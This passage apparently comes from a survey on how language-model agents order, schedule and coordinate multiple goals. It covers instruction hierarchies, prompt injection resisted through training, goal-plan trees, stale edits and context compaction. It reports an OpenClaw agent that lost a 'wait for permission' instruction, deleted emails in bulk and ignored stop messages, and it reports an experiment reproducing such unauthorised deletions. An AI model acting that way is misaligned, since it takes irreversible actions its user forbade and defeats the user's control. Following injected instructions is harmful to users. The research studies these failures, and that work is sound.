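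*HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) was prompted by an incident in which 11 coding agents shared one account with a model provider. Three crashed when their connections failed, wasting about 135,000 tokens. The paper argues that the provider had enough capacity for all 11 and that the three crashed because the agents sent too many requests at once.

HiveMind limits how many requests can be in progress. It halves the limit when errors occur or replies become slow, then raises it gradually. Waiting tasks start in order of priority level, then estimated length (shortest first), then arrival. A task that depends on another must wait for that task to finish.

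Agyemang and colleagues ran their main tests on a simulated model service. With ten or more agents, 72% to 100% of them failed without HiveMind, and 0% to 18% failed with it. They also tested real models on local servers, where no agents failed in the reported comparison, with or without HiveMind. Those servers queue requests themselves, so that test shows only that HiveMind adds little delay.

With only the limit on requests in place, 9 of 11 agents failed, though the researchers had expected the limit to be enough by itself. Automatic retries mattered most. When the researchers switched off only the retries, 7 agents failed, and when they switched off only the limit, none did. They never switched off the priority ordering, so its effect is unknown. A task's priority stays fixed after it is submitted, and HiveMind doesn't stop two agents from writing to the same file.

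Both projects schedule many agents, each with its own job. Neither tested how a single agent should order several goals of its own.

### Planning agents with deadlines

Researchers had worked on how to prioritize goals before agents used language models. Traldi, Bruschetti and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time BDI Agents*, built a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent in which every goal had a deadline and a priority number. The agent chose the highest-priority goals that it could start and, for each one, found or generated a plan that would meet the deadline. A lower layer divided the plans into small tasks and ran the tasks with the earliest deadlines first.

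The agent was tested in a video game in which robots collect resources. In one run, the planner produced a valid plan that would reach the goal in 600 time units. But at the fourth step, the robots' simultaneous actions would have needed more computing capacity than the system had, so the agent couldn't schedule the plan. The planner had accounted for deadlines but not computing capacity.

The design had two limitations that would matter even more today. It ignored the time spent planning, and planning can be much of the work for an agent built on a language model. It also responded to outside events only after finishing the tasks already scheduled. When a player added a second robot at time 15, the agent took it into account only at time 20, after the first robot had finished its move.

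### What a single number leaves out

All these schedulers eventually rank goals in a single order. Beaudoin and Sloman doubted that this is always possible. A person may be able to rank goals by their benefit to health, and separately by their benefit to friendships, but have no common scale for comparing a run with dinner with friends. In that case the goals are only partly ordered, meaning that for some pairs neither goal ranks above the other. They add that a common scale would make preferences transitive (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C would prefer A to C), and that people's preferences aren't always transitive.

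An office agent can run into the same difficulty. Suppose it has three tasks and compares them on three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Flight | Email | Repair |
| Importance | Repair | Flight | Email |
| Little effort needed | Email | Repair | Flight |

If the agent compares two tasks at a time and prefers the one that wins on more criteria, it ranks the flight above the email, the email above the repair, and the repair above the flight. An agent that reconsidered after every step could keep switching among the three tasks, losing time at each switch. A weighted score would prevent this, but the order would then depend on weights the user may never have chosen.

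People's inconsistency isn't a good reason to build an inconsistent agent, but an agent can be consistent without ranking every pair of tasks. With a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked, it can still choose what to run next. It can do the tasks that clearly come first and ask the user about the rest, or choose arbitrarily if the order matters little.

A goal's value may also depend on the agent's other goals. In *GROVE*, Leask gives the example of a Mars rover that spots a new rock on its way to collect several others. A number assigned to the new rock alone can't express whether it is worth collecting, because that depends on whether the rover has room for it, which other rock it might have to leave behind, and how much progress the rover has already made.

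Leask proposes that the agent compare whole courses of action. The agent considers the ways of interleaving its plans, rules out those it couldn't carry out, and picks the one it prefers. But the number of interleavings grows very quickly. Two plans of ten steps each can be interleaved in 184,756 ways, so Leask also proposes a version that examines only a sample.

Sharma and Shah also propose giving an agent's scheduler more information, including budgets, risk and the dependencies between tasks. Besides choosing what runs next, the scheduler could ask for a person's approval, slow an agent down or suspend it. Sharma and Shah don't say how to weigh budgets, risk and dependencies against one another, which is hard without a common scale.

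### Who may set a priority

If a priority is stored as a number in the harness's queue, ordinary software can control who changes it. But text from a subagent or a web page may also change a priority that is written in the context.

The main defence within the model is training it to rank instructions by their source. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes the ranking used at OpenAI. The model provider's system instructions come first, then those of the application's developer, then the user's, then text that tools return. The model should go through the sources in that order, each time narrowing the acceptable responses to those that the source's instructions also allow. If that would leave no acceptable response, the model should ignore the conflicting instruction.

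For example, a company may forbid its agent to spend more than $500, and a user may ask the agent to book a flight. A flight that costs $500 or less satisfies both. If an airline's page contains an instruction to buy a $900 ticket immediately, the agent should disregard it.

A model has to recognise an instruction before it can rank it, and the source of a piece of text doesn't by itself show whether the text is an instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) describes an email that is only information in one situation but amounts to a request to share confidential project details in another.

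Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks in which a high-ranked source set a rule and a second model kept writing lower-ranked messages to make it break that rule. Its average score across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. People paid to attack the model and refine their attempts succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before training and 11.7% afterwards. The model's score on conflicts between system and developer instructions stayed at 86%, and it did slightly worse in ordinary chat after training.

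Even a trained model may not follow the ranking of requests. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a lower-priority user request can carry too much weight inside the model and override the system's instructions. Tests may also miss failures that occur during real work. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that IHEval, an earlier test of tool use, supplied the tool calls and their results in advance, so the model never chose its own actions in a changing environment.

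Four ranks are too few for many workplaces, because colleagues who share an agent all count as "the user", whatever their seniority. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, which gives a model ten pairs of levels to keep in order, compared with 66 pairs for twelve levels.

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on instructions labelled with numbered ranks, using up to twelve levels. To pass one of the 853 tasks, a model had to follow every instruction that outranked the ones it conflicted with. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the most tasks, 42.7%, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%. On coding tasks, accuracy fell as the number of levels grew, even though the number of instructions to follow stayed the same. GPT-5.4's result on 16.4% of coding tasks switched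 between pass and fail when the rank numbers changed slightly but their order did not. More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's coding score from 15.5% to 60.9%. These models date from early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

Ranking instructions by source settles conflicts between them, but it doesn't determine whether the repair or the flight comes first, because the agent can do both. If the developer explicitly asks for the repair first and later for the flight first, the later instruction applies, because OpenAI's rule is to follow the most recent of several instructions with equal authority.

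Authority is also different from urgency. An alert that the database is running out of space comes from a tool, so it has the lowest rank, but it may be the most urgent item the agent receives. A sensible harness would let the agent use facts from the alert, such as "the disk will be full in ten minutes", but not follow instructions in it. The agent could then handle the problem first under a rule the developer had set in advance.

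Zhang and colleagues assume that trusted software has already assigned the ranks, for example from the sender's role or a file's location. An office would first have to decide on those ranks, including whether the sales director's report comes before the developer's repair.

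## When work on one goal undoes another

An agent can put its goals in a sensible order and still spoil one of them while working on another. Suppose it leaves the billing repair to arrange the trip to Lisbon, and deletes old files to make room for the travel documents. If those files held the only copy of the original records, it can no longer undo the date conversion. The trip might also use up money that the developer had set aside for a test server. Or the agent might check that Thursday is free, switch to an email that puts a meeting on that day, and then book a Thursday flight without checking again.

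These are all forms of interference between tasks that might each have gone well alone. One task removes something another needs, uses up a resource they share, or changes something already checked for the other. Confusion inside the model's context can also do damage, but it has different causes.

In the 2000s, researchers developed ways for a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent to detect such conflicts before acting. These methods need a record of what each step requires and changes, which today's agents usually lack.

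### Goal-plan trees

A precondition must be true when a step or plan starts, and an in-condition must stay true while it runs. An effect is anything the step or plan makes true or false. Yao, Logan and Thangarajah (2014), in *SP-MCTS-based Intention Scheduling for BDI Agents*, give the example of a plan to buy groceries, whose precondition is having money and whose in-condition is being at the store. If the agent leaves the store halfway through to work on another goal, the in-condition becomes false and the plan fails.

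A goal-plan tree lays out all the ways an agent has of reaching a goal. For a request to buy an office chair, it might look like this:

- Goal: get an office chair
  - Plan A: pay from the account
    - Action: order the chair
    - Action: transfer $500
  - Plan B: pay on credit
    - Action: order the chair
    - Smaller goal: arrange the credit
      - Plan: use the shop's own credit
      - Plan: use a credit card

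The agent needs only one of the plans under a goal, but it has to complete every step in the plan it picks. An agent with several goals has a tree for each one. It has to choose a path through every tree and an order for all the steps, so that every precondition is true when its step begins and every in-condition stays true for as long as required.

### Comparing summaries

It would take too long to examine every combination of paths each time a request arrives. The method of Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff (2003), in *Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents*, avoids this by attaching a summary to each goal:

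1. The agent's designers record the conditions and effects of each plan.
2. Starting at the bottom of the tree, the software passes these upwards, so that a plan's summary includes those of its smaller goals.
3. Where a goal has several plans, a requirement or effect is definite if all of them share it and possible if only some do.
4. When a new goal arrives, the agent compares its summary with the summaries of the goals already under way.
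5. If even the possible effects do no harm, the new goal can start. If a conflict is definite, the agent suspends the new goal until it is safe.
6. If a conflict is only possible, the agent can start but has to protect what the other goal relies on. Before each step, it checks whether the step would break an in-condition or undo an effect that a later step needs. If so, it delays the step or picks another plan.

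Suppose the account holds $1,000. The agent has booked a hotel that requires keeping $700 available as a deposit until check-out, and the developer now asks for the $500 chair.

| Goal | Effect or requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel | At least $700 stays available until check-out | Definite |
| Chair | The balance falls by $500 | Possible: true of plan A only |

Plan A would leave $500 in the account, too little for the hotel. Plan B uses credit and would not change the balance, so the conflict is possible but not definite. The agent can order the chair immediately as long as it chooses Plan B.

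If the shop didn't offer credit, every plan for buying the chair would take $500 from the account, and the conflict would be definite. The agent would then suspend the purchase until the hotel released the deposit at check-out. But if the hotel were going to keep the $700 as payment, waiting wouldn't help, because only $300 would remain.

Shaw, Farwer and Bordini (2008), in *Theoretical and Experimental Results on the Goal-Plan Tree Problem*, also distinguish reusable resources, such as a communication channel, from consumable ones, such as energy. They summarise a goal's needs as a best case and a worst case. The chair takes between $0 and $500 from the account and the hotel ties up $700, so together they need between $700 and $1,200. The account covers the best case but not the worst, so the choice of plan again matters.

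With this comparison, the agent can find only conflicts that appear in the designers' records. If the hotel also placed a hold on the credit card and nobody had recorded it, the agent would choose credit and might then find that the card had too little credit left to buy the chair.

A scheduler needs to know a plan's temporary effects to decide what can run alongside it, and its final effects to decide what can run afterwards. Suppose a plan converts the billing records to a new format, runs a test and converts them back. The records end up unchanged, but invoices that go out during the test would be wrong. Yao, de Silva and Logan therefore use both kinds of effect in *Reasoning about the Executability of Goal-Plan Trees*. They point out that Thangarajah and colleagues counted every definite effect a plan has along the way, while an earlier method by Clement and Durfee counted only those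 that hold at the end.

### The cost of summaries

Summaries could become very large. If each goal has two plans and each plan has two smaller goals, each level of the tree has four times as many goals as the one above. Five levels down there are 1,024, and the summary at the top may have to include conditions from all of them. Shaw and colleagues, citing Clement and Durfee, warn that the amount of information could grow exponentially with the size of the tree.

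One response is to use fewer summaries. Shaw and Bordini represented goals and plans as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places as steps run. This let an agent avoid clashes and combine shared work without any summaries. When Shaw and colleagues later applied the approach to resources, they found they still needed some summaries, but could reduce each branch to totals for its best and worst cases.

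In the first test, an agent had 30 goals that drew on five resources, and each set-up was repeated 50 times. A simpler agent started every goal at once and spread its resources over too many of them. The reasoning agent started only the goals it had enough resources to complete, and finished all of those. When resources were scarce or moderate, it achieved 36% to 96% more goals than the simpler agent in a similar amount of time. In a second test with 20 goals, the simpler agent failed some even when resources were plentiful, because its plans overwrote values that other plans needed.

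The trees were artificial, and the researchers built the Petri nets by hand. Shaw and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. An agent can check a proposed schedule quickly, but no known method finds one quickly for every large set of trees. Compact summaries help in many cases but don't remove that difficulty.

### Simulated futures

Another reply is to give up on a complete analysis and sample. The scheduler built by Yao, Logan and Thangarajah imagines many possible futures and takes the next step that leads to the best one. It adapts a search method designed for single-player puzzles, and repeats four phases:

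1. *Selection.* It follows a promising sequence of steps from the present situation until it reaches the edge of what it has explored.
2. *Expansion.* It adds every step the agent could take next, leaving out any whose precondition is false or whose effects would break an in-condition in force.
3. *Simulation.* It picks one of the new steps and plays out random futures from there, each lasting until the agent has achieved every goal or has no possible step left. The score is the number of goals achieved in the best of these futures.
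4. *Back-propagation.* It passes the score back along the path, replacing any lower score.

In the chair example, paying from the account would break the hotel's in-condition, so the scheduler leaves that step out while the $700 must stay available. The agent can achieve both goals in futures where it uses credit. The scheduler finds this without a summary, though it still needs each plan's conditions and effects. It can also stop whenever its time runs out and use the best answer so far.

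The test gave the scheduler 20 goal-plan trees with a high level of interference and let it run 1,000 rounds of 100 simulations each, or 100,000 in total. The agent achieved all 20 goals in all 50 trials. The summary method also achieves all 20 on similar trees, so the test was too easy to show whether simulation does better. Scoring a step by its best simulated outcome is reasonable when the agent controls everything that happens. It is riskier when prices change or other people intervene, because a step may score well due to one lucky simulation in a hundred.

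Both methods initially treated a plan's conditions as a block, without looking at its individual actions, which can hide solutions. Suppose one plan puts the billing website into maintenance mode, installs an update and ends maintenance mode. A second task is to copy the database, which is possible only in maintenance mode. The copy has to happen partway through the first plan, but a scheduler that handles only whole plans may never place it there.

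Later work by Yao, de Silva and Logan added actions to the summaries, starting from single actions and including those with uncertain outcomes. An effect is definite if every outcome has it and possible if only some do. In *Progressing Intention Progression* (2017), Logan, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith described the whole task as a single problem of choosing, at each moment, which step of which goal to advance to get the best overall result. "Best" might mean the most goals achieved, the most important goals achieved, or the most deadlines met. They called for a competition in 2018, with a common file format and a generator of random trees, because research groups had been using different terms and test cases. They found that agents written in the programming languages then available mostly just alternated between goals unless a programmer worked out something better by hand.

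### When one step serves two goals

Work on one goal can also help with another. If the billing repair and the yearly archive both need a fresh copy of the database, one copy can serve both. Shaw and colleagues tested this by giving several goals the same effect, so that the agent needed only one plan to produce it. The reasoning agent ran significantly fewer plans than the simpler one. When resources were in moderate supply, the saving left enough for goals it couldn't otherwise have achieved.

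When goals share a step, the agent has to track which goals need it and when. If the developer cancels the repair just before the agent copies the database, the agent still has to make the copy for the archive. And if the repair is due today and the archive in December, the agent has to decide whether today's copy will still be recent enough.

### What language-model agents lack

An agent built on a language model usually has no goal-plan tree to check. It makes up its plan as it goes, and its tools are described in ordinary language. There may be no record that a tool called "send payment" lowers the balance, or that another task needs the balance to stay above $700. The model can often infer these facts, but the harness can't check them.

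Li and colleagues found that parallel tool calls and agents write to shared files without the locks or all-or-nothing transactions that protect data in ordinary databases, so updates can be lost.

Work on one goal usually undoes work on another through a stale edit, in which a task overwrites newer work because it read the file before that work was saved. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related fault called a stale read. One agent reads a file and writes a program that uses a function in it, while another agent renames the function. The program then fails, even though both agents did their own jobs correctly.

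A single agent can make the same mistakes. It might read the account balance, spend an hour on the billing repair and then pay for the chair, relying on a balance that is still in its context but out of date.

Li and colleagues tested whether three coding agents would save an edit based on an outdated read of a file. They first replaced the model with a script to see what the harness would permit. Claude Code's own writing tool rejected the edit, but the writing tools in Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overwrote the newer text. A shell command overwrote it in all three agents. When a real model did the work, it kept the newer text in all 99 valid runs, either by rereading the file or by adding to the end.

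So a careful model may often avoid the fault even though nothing forces it to. However, the runs used only one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and the result may not hold for a file that the agent read hours earlier. Such losses also occur in real software. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) used the project's own test to reproduce one in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance.

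It is less clear how common these conflicts are. Yang and colleagues attribute a large share of published multi-agent failures to stale reads and similar faults. They include a category called "inter-agent misalignment", which made up 36.9% of failures in one survey, but that label is too broad to show how many of those failures were conflicts of this kind. Khan argues that existing surveys mostly record other problems, such as repeated steps, because current tests rarely make agents compete for the same data.

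### Locks, retries and repairs

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured a case in which two agents produced a bad result even though they never changed the same thing. A faulty update had left three services on a computer cluster running the wrong software version. One agent had to find and repair them. The other had to set up a canary of a service, running the same version as the original. A canary is a trial copy that will later take a small share of real traffic.

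The first agent listed the services before the canary existed. The second read the version number before the first had corrected it. Both reported success, but the canary had the faulty version. If either agent had finished before the other began, the canary would have had the correct version.

The usual standard for tasks that run at the same time is serializability, which means that the outcome matches what would have happened had the tasks run one after another, in some order. Any order meets this standard, even one the user wouldn't prefer, so an agent may still need a priority rule.

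Lyu and colleagues compared three ways of meeting it:

- With locks, a task reserves everything it reads or changes until it finishes.
- With abort and retry, tasks run freely, but if something a task has read changes, the system discards its work and restarts it.
- With notify and repair, the system tells the agent what has changed. The agent judges whether the change matters and redoes only the steps that depended on the old value.

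They ran ten pairs of tasks, each pair ten times, and chose the pairs so that they would conflict.

| Method | Average speed (one task at a time = 1) | Time in the canary case | Canary's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task at a time | 1 | 50.2 seconds | Correct |
| No coordination | About 1.5 | 31.8 seconds | Faulty |
| Locks | 1.04 | 53.1 seconds | Correct |
| Abort and retry | 0.93 | 63.7 seconds | Correct |
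| Notify and repair | 1.4 | 32.8 seconds | Correct |

Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly. Locks saved almost no time because agents read so much of the cluster. Each agent began by listing the whole cluster, which locked everything on the list, and then waited for something the other had locked. These deadlocks averaged 0.81 per run. Abort and retry used 1.83 times as many tokens as running one task at a time, because each restart discarded the work done so far, about 32 seconds' worth in the canary case.

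Notify and repair used 15% more tokens. In the canary case, the second agent learned that the version had changed and corrected that one setting. The system ranks the agents at the start and sends notices only from earlier-ranked agents to later-ranked ones, so that two agents don't endlessly overturn each other's work. The method relies on the model's judgement, and in five runs out of a hundred the agent misjudged what a notice meant for its task.

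Khan measured a smaller overhead for retries. On one workload, a method that rejects a write if the data behind it has changed added about 8% to token use, while locking multiplied token use by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are compatible with those from Lyu and colleagues, because the overhead of retries grows in proportion to how often tasks collide, and Lyu and colleagues designed their tasks to collide. For an agent repairing an invoice and booking a flight, checking before each write may add little overhead.

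A version check rejects a write if the record has changed at all, even if someone has only corrected the spelling of a street. A condition check rejects it only if the fact the write depends on, such as "the balance is at least $1,200", is no longer true. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) compared the two with sixteen programs writing at once and a pause of 0.3 seconds between reading and writing. When 10% of the writers were making harmless changes, unchecked writes were unsafe on 66% of attempts. Neither check let an unsafe write through. But when 70% of the writers were making harmless changes, 77.8% of attempts finished safely with the condition check and only 33.5% with the version check. A condition check is in effect a precondition, so someone has to write down what the step needs.

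### Separate workspaces

Coding agents more often avoid conflicts by working on separate copies of a project. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, can create a worktree, which is an extra folder with its own branch of the project. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) explains that agents can't see each other's edits that are not yet saved to Git's history, and that any clash appears when someone merges the branches, at which point ordinary tools can detect it.

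In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compare agents sharing a folder with agents working in separate worktrees. A manager agent divided the work among two or four others, and in the shared folder it told them to keep to different files. The tasks came from PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce research papers, and Commit0-Lite, which asks them to write Python libraries.

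| | PaperBench | Commit0-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a single agent | 57.2 | 53.1 |
| Several agents, shared folder | 55.5 | 56.1 |
| Several agents, separate worktrees | 63.3 | 59.1 |
| Cost of worktrees (single agent = 1) | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Time with worktrees (single agent = 1) | 1.2 | 2.3 |

Worktrees gave the best scores, but the teams took longer than one agent working alone because merging and testing still happened one branch at a time. The teams also took several times as many steps as the single agent, so part of their advantage may come from extra work. The comparison between worktrees and a shared folder is fairer, since those teams took similar numbers of steps. It suggests that separating agents works better than telling them not to interfere with each other.

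Worktrees aren't completely separate. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code blocks an agent in a worktree from editing the main copy, but worktrees of the same project share its Git history and, on most systems, any standing permission the user has given to run a command.

Two changes can merge cleanly and still be incompatible. In the example of the renamed function, the agents edit different files, so Git merges them without reporting a conflict, and the program fails when it runs. *Claim Plane* (2026) therefore has agents declare what they intend to change before they write, so that software can reject incompatible plans early. *AgentRoom* (2026) puts agents in one shared workspace that merges their typing character by character, but it also requires them to claim files first, because two edits can both be kept and still break the code.

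Claiming a task with a lock stops two agents from doing it at the same time, but without a shared record of finished work, an agent may repeat it later. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) found that agents with only locks repeated finished work more often than agents in the other set-ups it compared.

In interviews for *ParallelPilot* (2026), 11 of 14 participants said they divided work among their coding agents so that the agents wouldn't touch each other's output. One who had let tasks overlap spent longer reconciling the results than it would have taken to do the tasks in sequence. For the same reason, if the billing code needs a second change, the developer's agent should probably finish the repair and then make the change itself, instead of giving it to a subagent.

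### Effects outside the workspace

An agent can copy a folder of code, but not a bank account, an inbox or the last seat on a flight. For things it can't copy, the alternative is to control when an action becomes final. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) does this by placing a layer of software between the agent and its tools and sorting actions by whether they can be reversed.

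In one example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, and then sends a confirmation email. It makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them. The layer holds back the email and tells the agent it is queued. If all the bookings succeed and no earlier task can still affect them, the layer releases the email. If the flight fails, the layer cancels the other bookings in reverse order and discards the email.

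Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on customer-service tasks in which they made 30% of tool calls fail. With Atomix, the agent completed 57% of tasks without leaving anything to clean up, compared with 0% to 7% for six other methods. A seventh method, which restored a saved state and replayed the work, reached 53%, but 30 tasks are too few to tell whether Atomix did better. In a separate test, Atomix blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have.

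The protection has limits that an ordinary database transaction doesn't. Cancelling a hotel booking may incur a fee, and the hotel may have turned another guest away in the meantime. The layer also depends on developers to label every tool. If a label omits something the tool changes, two tasks can conflict without the layer detecting it.

Recent designs are therefore returning to declared conditions and effects, as in the goal-plan tree. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes annotating an agent's skills with their effects. Lyu and colleagues had a second agent write the declarations. When a working agent needs a missing tool, the second agent builds it, lists what it reads and changes, and adds a way to undo those changes. For example, a tool that deletes a database first saves a copy. Payments and external emails can't be undone, so the system holds them until every earlier-ranked agent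 has finished.

The tool-building agent started with no tools and built 25 over 71 cluster-maintenance tasks, half of them within the first 13 tasks. The working agent completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent that typed its own commands, and the total cost was 14% lower, including the cost of building the tools. Most of that gain had little to do with interference. The list of tools served as a checklist of things to examine, such as whether two services used the same port. Still, the test suggests that declaring effects needn't make an agent slower or more expensive. It didn't measure how often the declarations were incomplete, which matters because other agents aren't notified of changes that a tool's declaration omits.

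## When tasks mix in a language model's context

The billing repair and the flight to Lisbon can disrupt each other if a single agent handles both, even if they have no files, money or deadlines in common. The model chooses each action by reading one text that contains both tasks, and any part of that text can influence the choice. Suppose the agent has listed some flights and the developer replies, "Don't change anything until I've checked my calendar." The developer means the booking, but the sentence is still in the context when the agent is about to edit the billing code, and the agent may abandon the edit.

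An operating system prevents this kind of mixing by giving each process its own memory. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found no deliberate equivalent in the agents it examined, where tools that run one after another add their results to the same context.

As a language model produces each word, its attention mechanism sets how much each part of the earlier text contributes. Training teaches the model to give irrelevant text little weight, but that text can still affect the output. The model also has to identify which text is irrelevant, and a sentence like the developer's contains few clues.

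Tian, Hu and Du (2026) tested such a case in *Context as a Resource*. In 12 trials, an agent was working on a coding job when its user asked for a briefing and told it to only read the code, not modify it. The restriction applied only to the briefing. An agent that kept everything in one context passed 4 of the 12 trials, while a system with a separate context for each task passed 11. On 30 pairs of unrelated everyday errands, the single-context agent passed 28 and the other system passed 27. An agent can therefore often keep unrelated tasks in one context without trouble, as long as neither contains an instruction that could apply to the other.

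### Experiments on switching tasks

In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) made what they believed was the first attempt to measure the effect of switching tasks in a conversation. They gave a model up to six exchanges on one kind of task, such as judging whether film reviews were positive, with the correct answers filled in. They then asked it a question from a different task, such as a multiple-choice question in abstract algebra. They compared its accuracy on these final questions with its accuracy on the same questions without the earlier exchanges.

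They tried 15 switches across five datasets. The table shows how accuracy on the algebra questions changed after six earlier exchanges.

| Earlier task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | −10% | −8% | −19% | −23% |
| Judging film reviews | +2% | −9% | −13% | +12% |
| Questions about tweets | −14% | −8% | −12% | −8% |
| Algebra (no switch) | +16% | 0% | −1% | +33% |

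Most task switches lowered accuracy, but Mistral-7B did better at algebra after reading film reviews. Some margins of error are wide, such as the one for GPT-3.5's 14% fall, which is about 12 points either way. When the last request was a film review, almost every change was under 3%.

Gupta and colleagues also proposed a measure that doesn't require the correct answer. It takes the answer *r* that the model would give with no history and compares how probable the model finds it without and with the earlier conversation:

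τ = average of log [ *P*(*r* | request) / *P*(*r* | request, history) ]

A positive τ means that the history made the model less confident in its original answer. A developer could calculate τ for a deployed agent if the model's probabilities were available, which they weren't for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Predicting τ or the loss of accuracy in advance is harder. Gupta and colleagues found no link between the harm and the length of the earlier answers, and only a weak link with how different other language models rated the two tasks. A user therefore can't reliably tell which tasks will clash from how different they are.

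Comparing a switched conversation with no conversation at all mixes up two possible causes. The unrelated exchanges might do the harm, or the model might do worse after any earlier exchanges because it has more to read. Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026), in *Multimodal Task Interference*, separated these by giving the model a history in both conditions. In one, the earlier exchanges came from a different task. In the other, the same number came from the task the model was about to do. Their measure of interference is

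100 × (score after a switch − score after the same task) / score after the same task

They tested four models on six datasets, three with text alone and three with images, to find which kind of mismatch did the most harm. Switching from text to images did. After five text exchanges, scores on image tasks were 19% to 43% lower than after five image exchanges, while switching from images to text lowered scores by less than 8%. A change in the form of the answer, such as from multiple choice to free text, had the next largest effect, though for histories of three or five exchanges it was statistically clear only for GPT-4.1-mini. Whether the tasks required the same kind of reasoning made hardly any difference.

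This control has its own drawback, because earlier exchanges on the same task serve as worked examples. Gupta and colleagues found that six solved algebra problems raised Mistral-7B's algebra accuracy by a third. Some of the 19% to 43% fall may therefore come from the absence of helpful examples. A model that has just seen five image questions with one-word answers can copy the format, but after five mathematics problems it has to guess it. An office agent asked to book a flight wouldn't normally have five solved bookings in its context, so the fall probably overstates what it would lose by having worked on invoices first.

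### Several tasks with delayed results

Those experiments used short questions and no tools. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that each take several tool calls. It used 712 combinations of two or three tasks, such as renaming a file, converting a list of numbers and commenting on a social media post. The agent made one call at a time, and each result came back after a delay. If a task's next step depended on that result, the agent could wait or work on another task.

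An agent completed a combination only if it completed every task in it, which meant making all the required calls and leaving the simulated system in the right state. Of the 19 models, GPT-4.1 completed the most combinations, at 38.06%. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 32.44%, GPT-5 31.32%, and Llama-3.1-8B only 1.26%.

The scores for individual tasks were much higher, at 67% for GPT-4.1 and 61% for GPT-5. Multiplication explains most of that gap. If an agent has a 67% chance of completing each task, and its failures are independent, it will complete both of two tasks 45% of the time (0.67²) and all three of three tasks 30% of the time (0.67³). GPT-4.1 completed about 49% of the pairs and 32% of the triples, so its low overall score is not evidence that the tasks interfered with one another.

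A comparison with immediate results shows more. Llama-3.3-70B completed 21% of pairs when each result came back at once, but only about 9% when results were delayed. Shi and colleagues found several kinds of failure in the records:

- **Acting too early.** The agent made the next call in a task before it had the result that the call depended on, and sometimes invented the missing value.
- **Neglecting a task.** Some models began with the task listed last and never returned to the earlier ones. This was more common with three tasks than with two, and it almost disappeared in models with around 70 billion parameters.
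- **Confusing tools.** An agent in the middle of a data-processing task might call the flight-booking tool. It then often failed to recover.

Frequent switching didn't in itself lead to success. Some small models moved between tasks as readily as GPT-4.1 but lost track of what each task was waiting for.

The ranking of the models is less certain than it looks from the main results, because it changed when Shi and colleagues delayed every result by two steps. GPT-4.1 fell to 26.4%, and Qwen-Max rose from sixth to first with 30.8%. Much newer models are now available, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do. The agents also received all their tasks at the start, so the test doesn't show how they would handle a goal that arrived partway through.

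### How instructions disappear when the context is shortened

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. As a long task nears that limit, most harnesses have a model summarise the work so far and then replace the earlier text with the summary. Developers call this compaction. It removes clutter from old tasks, but it can also remove an instruction that still applies.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction, according to posts by Yue that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. The agent began running commands to delete emails in bulk. Yue sent it three messages telling it to stop, but they had no effect, and she had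 to run to the computer it was working on.

OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete them. The explanation comes from Yue herself. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

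In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with an agent built on gpt-oss-120b. In each of 100 sessions, the user asked for suggestions and told the agent to wait for permission. After the context passed 100,000 tokens and the harness compacted it, the user sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletions.

| | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
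|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction repeated | 13 of 100 |

In 28 of the 30 sessions, the summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction prevented more than half of the violations but not all, so an agent can violate an instruction even when it is still in the context.

Wang and colleagues planted standing instructions in long records of chats, tool use and research, and had several models summarise them. On average, the summaries kept 17% of the instructions. Results were worst for contexts made by joining about 128 separate chats, and better when the context was short or stayed on one topic. An agent that moves among several goals for hours also builds up a long context on mixed topics. But the joined chats contained far more messages than the other records, so the mixture of topics may not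 be the main cause of the poor results.

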